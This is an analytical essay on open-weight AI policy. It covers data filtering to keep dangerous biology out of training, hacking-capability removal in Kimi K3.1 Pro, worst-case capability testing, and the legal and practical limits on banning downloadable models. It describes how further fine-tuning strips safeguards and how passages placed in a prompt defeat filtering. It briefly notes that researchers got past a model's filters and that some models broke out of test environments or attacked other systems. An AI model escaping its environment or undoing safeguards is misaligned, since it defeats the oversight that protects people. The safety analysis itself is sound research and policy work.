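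Both methods make a model harder to trick with prompts, but neither has held up well against people who can change the weights. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) reviewed earlier work and found that attackers could consistently undo such protections within several hundred steps of further training, and often fewer. They chose not to use a third method, TAR, designed for open-weight models, because it was expensive and delicate. Others had already found that it resisted tampering poorly and damaged the model's ordinary writing.

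In O'Brien and colleagues' tests, circuit breaking wore off quickly even with further training on data unrelated to biology. A company that adapts an open-weight model to its business could therefore disable the protection by accident and never find out.

### Leaving the knowledge out

*Deep Ignorance* instead tries to stop the model from learning the dangerous material at all. Researchers from the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford trained several versions of a model with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one version on unfiltered text and the others on filtered text.

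The filter's first stage searched each document for terms from a list drawn from 24,453 biology papers on subjects related to biological threats. More than 90 percent of documents passed this stage without further review. In the second stage, a small language model selected which of the rest to remove. The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed every document the first had flagged, about 8 or 9 percent of the total. Even with both stages, filtering added less than 1 percent to the computation used for training.

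The standard multiple-choice exam on the subject has four options per question, but a model that always picks the longest answer gets 46 percent right without knowing any biology. To address this, the researchers removed the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, and added a second test in which the model never saw the options side by side.

On the second test, the filtered models did no better than chance. After 10,000 steps of training on the kind of text that had been filtered out, they still did worse than the unfiltered model. The earlier protections had failed after less than a tenth as much training.

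That is a large improvement on a very low starting point. The researchers say that 10,000 steps isn't much, since anyone equipped to run a hundred can probably run many more. They think good data would be harder to get. The biology exam and its collection of papers cost over $200,000 to create, and they are a fairly harmless stand-in for truly dangerous material. A state weapons programme could easily pay that and already employs the experts, so the protection is mainly against individuals and small groups.

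When the researchers put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, though, the filtered models did almost as well as the unfiltered one. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences worked when the researchers attacked in both ways at once. Someone who already has the right passage needs the model less, which makes this weakness less serious. The risk is greater with AI agents that search the web on their own and bring together sources the user would never have found.

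In one failed experiment, the researchers taught the filtered models false biology, hoping to make the true version harder to learn. The models often scored higher on the threat questions afterward. The researchers suspect that even wrong text about biology made the models better at guessing.

Other evidence on data removal is limited and mixed. Lee and colleagues got a similar result at about the same time with models of up to 500 million weights, though they tested much weaker attacks. The effect of removing data from the training set of the DNA model Evo 2 was easier to reverse. Two other teams removed toxic and generally harmful text from the training data, and their models were sometimes easier to trick than models trained on it.

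O'Brien and colleagues suggest that data removal worked for biology but not for toxic text because dangerous biology depends on precise facts. Those facts appear in a small share of documents, which a developer can leave out. A model needs no special facts to become rude or willing to help with a crime, and it can pick up these traits from almost any text. If they are right, data removal is a good tool for a narrow set of subjects. Nobody has shown publicly that it works in a model the size of Kimi K3, which has about 400 times as many weights as theirs and might be able to infer missing facts from the surrounding science.

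### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the limits of removal

Hacking is a harder case than biology, and Moonshot AI published unusually good evidence about it in October 2026. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with much more post-training, mostly reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. During that training, the company noticed that the model was getting steadily better at breaking into software. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that Moonshot hadn't set out to teach hacking. The skill came from security material in the general training data and from security exercises among the reinforcement learning tasks.

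Before the open release, Moonshot removed both but kept the ordinary programming tasks. It then compared this version with one trained on everything. The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers. Each version got the source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to take control of the program.

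| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks on which the model fails, from 9.5 to 19 percent. But post-training had raised the score by 57 points, and the removal lowered it by fewer than 10, about a sixth of that gain. An attacker who wants fewer failures than K3.1 Pro still has can also download DeepSeek's model, which does slightly better.

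The most likely reason is that hacking is largely programming. To break into a program, a model has to read unfamiliar code, keep track of what happens in memory, guess what will go wrong and try again when the guess fails. Developers train the same skills when they want a good coding assistant. Removing security exercises from the training gives the model less practice and leaves out some useful tricks, but it can rediscover many of them. By contrast, a model cannot work out a virus's properties by reasoning alone.

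Another possible reason is that Moonshot removed data only from the later stages of training, while O'Brien and colleagues filtered everything from the beginning. K3 had already been trained on whatever its original data contained about security, so the comparison doesn't show what a complete removal would do. A complete removal would also have a drawback, because a model trained without any material on security flaws would probably write programs full of them.

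Moonshot defends the release by saying that open models shouldn't extend what any AI can do in hacking, and that K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been available to the public for at least three months. It also says open models help defenders, such as teams checking old software that rarely gets a security review. The argument about defenders is good. The comparison with closed models depends on treating those models as already available to attackers, but they come with filters and logs that a downloaded model lacks. People do get past filters, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable 5, but the company hosting the model can then respond.

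### Testing for the worst case before publication

In a worst-case test, the developer does more than switch off the model's safeguards. It builds the most dangerous version that a capable attacker could plausibly make, measures how dangerous that version is, and compares it with what people can already get. If the difference is small, publishing the weights adds little risk.

Before publishing gpt-oss, its open-weight models of August 2025, OpenAI trained them to be as capable as it could make them in biology and hacking. Wallace and colleagues reported in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) that the trained models still did worse than o3, a hosted OpenAI model that was itself below the company's "High" risk level in both areas. They raised the level of biological ability among open-weight models slightly at most. OpenAI cited these results as part of its reason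 for publishing gpt-oss.

Governments can run tests in the same period, though the 2026 example was less thorough. The UK's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation examined Kimi K3 while it was available only as a hosted model. They published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before the weights were due.

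The two institutes tested K3 on 41 recent flaws in the engine that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. K3 never took full control of the target, while the strongest closed models did so in about half the cases. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, but it finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. A human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the whole attack. The simulated network had no defenders, so real networks should be harder to attack. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these tasks.

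In these results, K3 was well behind the closed frontier models but ahead of GLM-5.2, which averaged 11 steps and had been the best open-weight model at hacking. Whether that counts as a small marginal risk depends on the comparison. K3 added nothing new relative to closed models, but it was a clear step up from what an attacker could already download and run unobserved. The second comparison seems better for deciding whether to publish, since publication makes the model available without a host. But if every developer releases a model only slightly more dangerous than the last open one, each can truthfully say that its model added little risk, even as the total risk keeps rising.

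The institutes tested K3 as Moonshot had trained it, without trying to make it more dangerous. Three months later, K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot built on K3, showed how much more capable the model could become. On the company's own test, the hacking score rose from 33.3 percent to 81 percent, even with the security data removed. K3's weights were public during most of that time, so another organisation with enough chips and skill could have attempted something similar. Few have Moonshot's resources, but a worst-case test should include those that do. O'Brien and colleagues warn that any such test gives only a lower limit on a model's capabilities, since somebody may later find a better way to draw them out. If that happens, the developer of a hosted model can repeat the test and change the safeguards, but if the weights are already public, a worse result would come too late to affect the decision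 to publish them.

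## Could a government ban an open-weight model?

A developer cannot switch off a model whose weights it has published, even if it later learns that the model is dangerous. A government can still punish people for distributing the file, forbid companies to use it, and refuse to buy anything built on it. Whether these measures amount to a ban depends on what the law allows and how many people with copies would obey. Americans began arguing about both questions in July 2026, after Moonshot released Kimi K3, a cheap, downloadable Chinese model that was not far behind the best American ones.

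### Export law mostly stops at publication

American officials have used export controls on AI more than any other tool, and Cremean (2026) notes that these controls cover information as well as goods. But the export regulations generally don't require a licence for "published" technology or software, meaning that anyone can get it and pass it on without restriction. This exclusion covers textbooks, conference papers and free software. On an ordinary reading, it also covers weights that anyone can download from Hugging Face.

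BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that writes these regulations, can make exceptions. Since 2020 it has controlled files that tell a 3D printer or a milling machine how to make a gun, even after somebody posts them on a public website. It could try to write a similar exception for model weights. An American developer would then need a licence to post a model where foreigners could download it, and would have to check every recipient's identity. An article in Just Security argues that such checks would destroy the core of open access while doing little about misuse inside the United States.

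The Biden administration chose to exclude published weights from its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which placed export controls on the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Gomes calls this the "open-weight paradox". A company would have needed a licence to sell a large model's weights to one bank in Brazil, but not to publish the same weights for anyone to download.

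BIS excluded open models because it judged that they were doing more good than harm at the time. The exclusion also had little practical effect, since Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest open models, was trained with well under half the computing power set as the threshold. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The rule's formal repeal in November 2026 left American export law with no general control on model weights, open or closed.

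The June 2026 order against Fable 5 did not test the exclusion for published material, because Anthropic had never published the model's weights. Mayer Brown's lawyers warned that if BIS now treats models themselves as controlled technology, the precedent could affect far more than one or two developers. Khawam (2026) concludes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help with models that are already public, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints.

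### Are weights speech?

A US ban would also have to comply with the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. The closest precedents come from the 1990s, when the government treated strong encryption software as a weapon and required a licence to export it. Posting the software online could count as exporting it.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. The State Department told him he needed a licence, and he sued. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled two to one in his favour in *Bernstein v. United States*. The judges reasoned that programmers use source code to express ideas to each other. They called the licensing system a prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking. Officials had wide discretion, no firm deadline and no court checking their decisions. But the ruling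 never became binding precedent, because the court withdrew it to rehear the case with more judges, and the government then relaxed its rules.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio who wanted to post encryption programs for his course, won a narrower ruling in 2000. In *Junger v. Daley*, another appeals court agreed that the First Amendment protects source code. It added that the government may regulate what a program does if the restriction serves an important interest and doesn't burden speech much more than necessary, a test lawyers call intermediate scrutiny.

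These cases are hard to apply to weights. Rozenshtein (2024) argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that people use source code to express ideas to one another, whereas weights work mainly as instructions for a machine. Nobody can learn what a model's developers think by reading its weights, the way a programmer can learn a method by reading source code.

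An essay in Lawfare takes the opposite view, arguing that language models are models of expressive activity and therefore have a claim to be "pure speech". If a court agreed, it would apply strict scrutiny, and the government would have to show that it had a compelling reason for a ban and no less restrictive way to achieve its aim.

Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* counters that ChatGPT's answers are hard to describe as one human communicating with another, since the model may tell a user that Paul is the best Beatle even if everyone at OpenAI disagrees. The essay accepts that weights may still have some First Amendment protection.

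The Beatles example is more persuasive about a model's answers than about publishing the model. Researchers publish weights partly so that colleagues can study them, much as Bernstein wanted to publish his program, and a ban would stop that exchange regardless of what the model outputs. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the First Amendment probably doesn't protect weights, but they would still class a restriction on open release as an administrative prior restraint.

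*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections, whether or not weights turn out to be speech. The Supreme Court set out such protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that censored films. A censor must decide quickly, and if it wants to block a film, it must go to court itself and prove its case there. The court must then rule promptly. For a model, that would mean a short, fixed review period, followed by a court ruling on any refusal. The June letter to Anthropic would be a poor template because it gave no detailed reasons.

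A ban on one model because of what it can do would probably stand a better chance than a ban on open models in general. In 2001 an appeals court upheld an order against the hacker magazine *2600*, which had posted a program for unlocking DVDs, because the order was aimed at what the program did. (The program stayed easy to find elsewhere.)

Banning a model because it is Chinese would raise other problems. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose the American market, largely because the app collected data on 170 million Americans. That reasoning doesn't apply well to a downloaded model, because weights running on an American company's own machines don't have to send anything to China. The main American sanctions statute also stops the president from blocking imports of "informational materials", and judges relied partly on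 this limit when they blocked Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok in 2020. Whether weights count as informational materials is unsettled. Congress could pass a new law, as it did for TikTok, but the First Amendment would still apply.

### What could the European Union recall?

Under Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission may request that the developer of a general-purpose model restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The Commission can fine a developer that doesn't comply. Before making a request, the Commission may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer of a model that poses systemic risk offers to reduce that risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and take no further action.

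The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems, the products built on models, but not for the models themselves. Withdrawing a system means keeping it from reaching more of the market. Recalling it means getting it back from the organisations that use it, taking it out of service, or disabling it.

The developer of a hosted model can do all of this itself. The developer of a published model can still withdraw it by deleting its own download page and asking Hugging Face to do the same, but it can do little to recall copies that people have already downloaded. A carmaker can recall a car because it can trace the owners, who want the fault fixed. The developer of a downloaded model has no complete list of who holds copies and can't disable them. Even if someone sent the file back, they would still have a copy.

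The developer may not even be able to withdraw its permission. Many developers publish weights under standard open-source licences, and one of the most common, Apache 2.0, grants an explicitly irrevocable copyright licence.

European authorities can also act against companies and public bodies that use the model. National regulators can order a company to withdraw or recall an AI system that presents a risk, which would include a software product with the model built in. But the Act puts no duties on people who use AI for purely personal purposes, so a hobbyist with a copy could keep running it.

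### One model, five layers

Suppose the United States bans a model with one trillion weights a week after its release, and the courts let the ban stand. The model's file is 500 gigabytes, and running it takes about eight H100 chips. The ban would have to work on five groups: the developer, the platforms that distribute the file, the cloud companies that rent out chips, the organisations that use the model, and people with their own hardware.

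An American developer would comply with a ban. Few companies can train such a model, and an official could check the download page in a few minutes. The ban would stop downloads from that page and probably prevent the release of the next version, but copies already downloaded would keep working.

A Chinese developer would have no duty to obey an American ban, though Washington could reduce its income. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) points out that Kimi K3's licence requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement with its developer, Moonshot. Sanctions could make it illegal for American cloud companies to sign one. Only the Chinese government could order the developer to stop publishing, and Sharma reports that it is considering export controls on the weights of Chinese companies' most advanced models.

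Hugging Face is an American company and would comply, probably within hours. Exact copies are easy to find because identical files have identical hashes, which are short fingerprints calculated from each file's contents. But altering a single weight changes the hash. By the end of the first week, volunteers would probably have posted compressed and fine-tuned versions under other names. Staff would have to search millions of models for these unless they had better tools for recognising modified copies.

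ModelScope, a Chinese platform run by Alibaba, would have little reason to take anything down. Neither would people who share files over BitTorrent, which passes pieces of a file directly between users' computers. In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but somebody posted them as a torrent about a week later. Meta sent takedown requests but could not stop the copies from spreading.

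The large cloud companies would also comply where their use of the model is visible. Many offer popular open models as ready-made services and would remove a banned one from their catalogues at once. The catalogues are public, so checking compliance would take almost no effort.

But a customer can also rent bare chips and load its own files. To the cloud company, a rental of eight H100s would look like any other small job. It would also fall far below the limit in the November rule on overseas data centres, since eight chips are about 1 percent of that limit. A cloud company could scan its customers' storage for known hashes, but encrypting or slightly altering the file would defeat the scan. A closer inspection would mean reading data that banks and hospitals pay the company to keep private. The main drawback would be losing customers over it, and small or foreign providers might not check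 at all.

A ban is easiest to enforce on public bodies, because the government controls what they buy. Sharma notes that Congress used the annual defence bill of December 2025 to order the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days. Most large companies would obey a ban too, since the savings from a cheaper model wouldn't justify the legal risk. Those that had fine-tuned the banned model would lose that work.

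A ban would be difficult because it is hard to know who uses the model. A joint report of 20 November by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, but that much of this is hard to track. Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, lists the report's main examples as Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which owns the coding tool Cursor. These companies used the models for customer assistance, coding projects and taking inventory.

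These companies briefed the committees themselves. A smaller business may not know which model it is using, because its software supplier may have fine-tuned and renamed one. To find such cases, a regulator would need supplier declarations, audits and tips from employees across thousands of companies, which would probably make this the most expensive layer to check thoroughly.

The two committees' chairmen compare Chinese models to the Huawei and ZTE equipment that small American phone companies bought because it was cheap. The cost of removing that equipment has grown from $1.9 billion to almost $5 billion, according to Sharma, and the work is unfinished after six years. A model should be much easier to replace. Removing a radio requires someone to climb a mast, whereas a company can often switch its software to another model and spend some weeks testing it.

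Few individuals own eight H100s, but those who do could run the model without a cloud company. Compressing it to 2.5 bits per weight would let more people do the same, because the file would shrink to about 313 gigabytes and the model would need about 375 gigabytes of memory, which five H100s can provide. Law-abiding hobbyists might delete their copies, but anyone else could keep running the model on a machine disconnected from the internet.

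Electricity use wouldn't reveal who was running a banned model. A server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts at most, roughly as much as an electric car charging at home. The police would have to search each computer, and they would need evidence to justify each search. They could get that evidence after an attack, when they already had a suspect, but not for everyone who might have downloaded the file.

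### The American fight over Chinese models

Kimi K3 revived plans that the Trump administration had dropped. According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), officials discussed four measures against Chinese models in 2025, but colleagues who worried about stifling innovation blocked all four. By July 2026 some of those colleagues, including the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, had left.

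| Measure | What it would do | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Require a licence to export American goods and technology to the developer | Threatened over distillation, not used |
| Sanctions | Restrict American dealings with the developer | Threatened, not used |
| Liability for hosts | Let American companies host Chinese models only if they guarantee security and pay for breaches | Discussed, not issued |
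| Supply-chain rules | Restrict Chinese models as a risk to American networks | Drafted in 2025 and dropped |
| Security advisory | Discourage American companies from using the models | Considered in 2025 and dropped |
| Purchasing bans | Keep certain models and suppliers out of government work | Adopted |
| Public disclosure | Make companies say on their websites that they use Chinese models | Under discussion |

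The Entity List, which gets the most attention, restricts what people may export to a company. An American who downloads a model isn't exporting anything, so Axios seems to have overstated the effect when it reported that adding a developer would "effectively cut off" American access without a licence. Zhipu, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, has been on the list since January 2025 and has kept publishing weights that Americans can download. A listing might still scare off cautious companies, and it would make it harder for the developer to buy American chips.

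Supply-chain rules would come closer to a ban. In 2024 the Commerce Department used its supply-chain powers to stop the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software to Americans or sending them updates. It did not punish people who kept the software. Antivirus software soon becomes useless without updates, but a downloaded model keeps working just as well without them.

Liability would probably have led many cloud companies to drop Chinese models without the government having to inspect anyone. No cloud company can guarantee the security of a model it didn't train, and many would not have accepted the risk.

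The administration's public complaint in July was that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, Trump's chief technology adviser, defended ordinary distillation and open models but condemned "large-scale, covert industrial distillation". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" when such distillation amounted to theft. Sanctions or a listing would let the government punish a particular Chinese developer without restricting open models in general.

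Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, doubts that the accusation could be true of Fable 5, which had not been out for long. The dates support some scepticism, because the June shutdown meant the public had had less than three weeks of access to Fable 5 in total when K3 appeared on 16 July. Moonshot could have used some of its outputs late in training, but could hardly have built the model on them. Masnick also rejects the word "theft", since American developers trained their own models on other people's work.

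### The industry letter and Anthropic's refusal

On 24 July, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promoted an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Its signatories argue that open models let businesses and universities use advanced AI without training their own, give customers control over their data, and keep a few companies from dominating the market. They ask for more computing power for start-ups and researchers, shared datasets and testing tools, and no "premature restrictions on open models". They also want laws targeted at unlawful extraction from closed models rather than broad limits on distillation.

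The signatories admit that a developer loses control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. They argue that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and that outsiders can find flaws in open models that a company might miss if it kept its model closed.

The letter doesn't mention China. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, none of the 25 original signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. Many had a commercial interest in open models. Nvidia, for example, sells the chips that run them, and Hugging Face distributes them. The list later grew to more than 230 organisations, including DoorDash, which the House committees would name in November.

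Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend. OpenAI's signature was a surprise, because two days before the letter, Axios had reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Anthropic was the only frontier developer to decline, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

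Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the refusal on 27 July. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has, a risk that doesn't depend on whether the weights are public. He also fears cyberattacks and biological attacks, and thinks open models may carry a higher risk of these. But he argued that forbidding American businesses to use open models would not help, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

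Amodei asked for three other measures: tighter controls on chips, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He disputed the letter's assumption that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He fears that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years to organise.

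David Sacks, the White House's outside adviser on AI, had already accused the leading closed developers of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competition. One of Axios' anonymous sources said that these companies or their allies brought the administration an idea for banning open models every three to five months. The source did not name the companies, and Amodei's statement contradicts that claim as far as Anthropic is concerned. Masnick argues that Anthropic opposes a ban in name while trying to ban everything that makes open models good.

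Masnick has a point about the effect, because limits on chips and distillation would weaken Chinese open models. Mandatory testing could also amount to a ban in some cases, because a test has little force unless developers must keep failing models private. But banning a particular model for a measured danger is easier to defend than banning a whole category. Anthropic would benefit from weaker open competitors, and Nvidia benefits when many companies run their own models, so neither side's arguments deserve extra weight for sincerity.

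### What Washington has adopted

By early December 2026 the United States had not banned Americans from downloading or using any open-weight model. According to Axios, the August framework for testing closed models explicitly does not restrict open models after release. Sharma said in September that every limit Congress had enacted worked through the government's own purchasing, and that a true ban on downloads might not be lawful.

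On 8 June the Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent to its list of Chinese military companies, according to Arnold & Porter's *China Imposes Export Control and Government Procurement Restrictions on Designated U.S. Companies* (2026). The Pentagon may not contract directly with companies on this list, and from 30 June 2027 it also may not buy goods or services that they produced or developed. The 2027 restriction could affect an American contractor whose product uses Alibaba's Qwen, depending on how officials apply the rule to a model inside another company's software.

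The Entity List has hardly changed. CSIS's *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026) found no additions after October 2025. Malay Mail's *DeepSeek, CXMT among Chinese firms awaiting US Entity List action* (2026) reported in June that the government had held off adding DeepSeek while it weighed the risks to trade. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found that officials still had not listed any of the developers over distillation by mid-October.

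Officials at the Treasury and the White House science office then discussed making American companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). Airbnb, for example, would have to disclose that its customer service agent uses Qwen. The embarrassment would discourage companies from using Chinese models without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing, though it was unclear in November whether the plan had much support. Disclosure would also give the government a partial list of users, which it would need for any later ban.

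Congress has mostly looked for alternatives to a ban. A bill described in The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. The House committees also recommend building an American alternative, finding out which models are running, and penalising illicit extraction.

### Stopping commerce or stopping an attacker

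Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* suggested that downloadable weights could make an outright ban nearly impossible. The AI reporter Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, says that people share published weights around the world "in minutes". He thinks a ban would stop only legitimate American companies and researchers, while bad actors abroad would still download the model.

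MacCarthy opposes a ban on open models as a category, but he wants the government to be able to ban a particular model if it fails a safety assessment. He argues that most people get weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or run them on the servers of companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which American law can reach. He expects that a banned model would still circulate illegally but would not appeal to ordinary companies. He adds that governments also outlaw guns, copyright infringement and child sexual abuse material, even though some people break those laws.

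MacCarthy and Peng largely agree that a ban would stop lawful businesses from using an open-weight model but not a determined attacker who has a copy. They disagree about whether that counts as success, which depends on what the ban is for.

If a ban is meant to keep American companies from depending on Chinese suppliers, or to punish a developer for distillation, removing the model from the large clouds and from company software would achieve most of that aim, even if thousands of hobbyists kept the file. Businesses would lose a cheap product, and security teams would lose a model they use for defence.

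A ban on business use could also prevent accidents, which Amodei's argument leaves out. MacCarthy worries about models that do unintended damage during ordinary work. If a model tends to break out of its test environment or attack other systems, as several did in the summer of 2026, even law-abiding companies add to the danger by running it, and they are the most likely to obey a ban.

The ban would barely affect an attacker who has already downloaded the file and owns or can rent the hardware. It might hinder someone less skilled, who would have to find an unofficial copy, trust that nobody had tampered with it, and set it up without a ready-made service. Those obstacles might deter a casual user, but probably not a ransomware gang. MacCarthy's comparisons are weaker here. Unlike a model file, a gun has to be manufactured and smuggled, and online piracy has survived decades of copyright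 law. Child sexual abuse material is illegal almost everywhere, whereas a model banned only in the United States would remain an ordinary product in other countries.

MacCarthy accepts that the real enforcement problem is companies and data centres abroad, and he proposes addressing it through cooperation with China. Until such cooperation exists, an American ban would be much better at stopping a company from building a coding assistant on a banned model than at stopping someone from using the model to plan a biological attack.

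## What does a restriction achieve if other countries keep publishing?

Most of the strongest open-weight models now come from China. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists the key releases since 2023. Of the ten between January 2025 and August 2026, nine are Chinese and the other is OpenAI's gpt-oss. American companies have begun to publish open-weight models again. Amazon released the weights of Ergo on 1 December 2026, but Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was already out and scores higher.

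If the United States stops one of its developers from publishing a model, attackers have to wait until somebody abroad publishes one that is just as good. How much the restriction achieves depends on how long that takes and on what defenders do in the meantime.

### How far behind are open models?

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap between open-weight and closed models in days, using an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that puts old and new models on one scale. Each open-weight model's lag is the time from the first day a closed model that scored at least as high was publicly available to the day the open model's weights came out. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and was 64 days behind it. Ergo scored level with Fable 5 and was 175 days behind. Earlier releases fall within the same range, with Llama 3.1 405B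 at 71 days, Kimi K3 at 95 and DeepSeek's R1 at 130.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked only at hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), which uses two kinds of test. One is a set of 70 short exercises in skills such as finding flaws in software. Some exercises suit a technically minded novice, and others suit a specialist with more than ten years' experience. Each model gets five attempts at each exercise. The best open-weight model at the time, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese developer Z.ai (also called Zhipu), did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out four months before GLM-5.2.

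In the other test, a simulated attack on a company network that the institute later also gave to Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The institute therefore put the gap at four to seven months. It had measured a gap of six to ten months for open models from January to September 2025.

Other estimates use broader tests. Epoch AI averages the lag since January 2026 on its own index of general ability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses data on the length of tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take a human. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares results on 17 benchmarks, eight of which keep their questions private.

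| Measure | Open models' lag | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General index, Kimi K3.1 Pro on release | 64 days | Raschka |
| The same model on 3 December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| General index, average since January 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Length of task completed | 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| Short hacking exercises, GLM-5.2 | 4 months | AISI |
| Simulated network attack, GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months | AISI |
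| Public benchmarks | 4–6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Private benchmarks | 8–10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |

Part of the spread comes from the choice of date. Kimi K3.1 Pro went from 64 to 93 days behind only because 29 days passed. The gap grows by a day every day and shrinks when the next strong open model appears.

The choice of test matters more. Developers can practise for a public benchmark, or its answers can end up in their training data, which probably explains much of the difference between results on public and private benchmarks. Long tasks also expose weaknesses that don't show up in short ones. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled in the simulated network because it lacked a hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. AISI has fewer tests of this kind, so it treats the result as weaker evidence. Results also go out of date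 quickly. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up?* scores each model relative to the best result of its era, which counts as 100. On that scale, DeepSeek v3 had almost caught up with GPT-4o in December 2024, with 94.1 against 95.5, but the comparison doesn't cover the closed models that came later.

All of these estimates compare open models with publicly available closed ones, but developers may have had private models with the same scores months earlier. The July estimate also measures how quickly open models caught up with closed models from before the spring. AISI saw some of its largest jumps in hacking ability in April 2026, with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and it says its results don't predict how soon open models will match those two.

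The most useful figure for judging a restriction is the gap in the specific ability that worries the government, measured on tasks the developer hasn't seen. AISI's estimate for hacking comes closest to this. None of these sources gives an equivalent for biology, and AISI warns against applying its figures to other subjects.

### What six months would buy

A restriction can prevent only a model's marginal risk, the harm it adds beyond what people could do with the next best alternative, and only until an equal model appears somewhere else:

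harm prevented = (monthly harm with the model − monthly harm with the next best alternative) × months until an equal model appears

Suppose the United States withholds a model that is unusually good at hacking, and a Chinese developer publishes an equally capable one six months later. With such a model, attackers do an extra $100 million of damage a month. Once defenders have spent six months using the model to find and repair flaws, the extra damage falls to $20 million a month. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how much the damage can depend on the defenders' work.

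| What happens | Extra damage over two years | Saved by the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| The developer publishes at once, and defenders start work that day | $960 million | – |
| The model stays private for six months, and defenders use it from the start | $360 million | $600 million |
| The model stays private for six months, but defenders start only when the foreign model appears | $840 million | $120 million |
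| The model stays private, but an equal foreign model is already public | $960 million | Nothing |

The delay alone saves $120 million, and the defenders' early start saves another $480 million. A government that also withheld each later model would keep attackers about six months behind indefinitely, unless foreign developers closed the gap.

Fable 5 gives a rough idea of how long a restriction can delay access to a model's abilities. It launched on 9 June 2026, and by 4 November Kimi K3.1 Pro had passed its overall score on Raschka's measure. So even if the June order had kept Fable 5 off the market for good, anyone with enough hardware could have run a model of about the same general ability within five months, though two models with the same overall score can differ a lot at hacking. Blocking Ergo on 1 December would have caused a shorter delay, and probably none unless Ergo is much better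 than K3.1 Pro at something dangerous.

A new open model can add risk even if it can't do anything new, because it may be cheaper to use. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI calculated that each task cost $12.50 with Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with DeepSeek's open-weight V4-Pro at the developers' advertised prices, though other providers may charge differently. At those prices, an attacker with a fixed budget could attempt about 45 times as many of these tasks with the open model.

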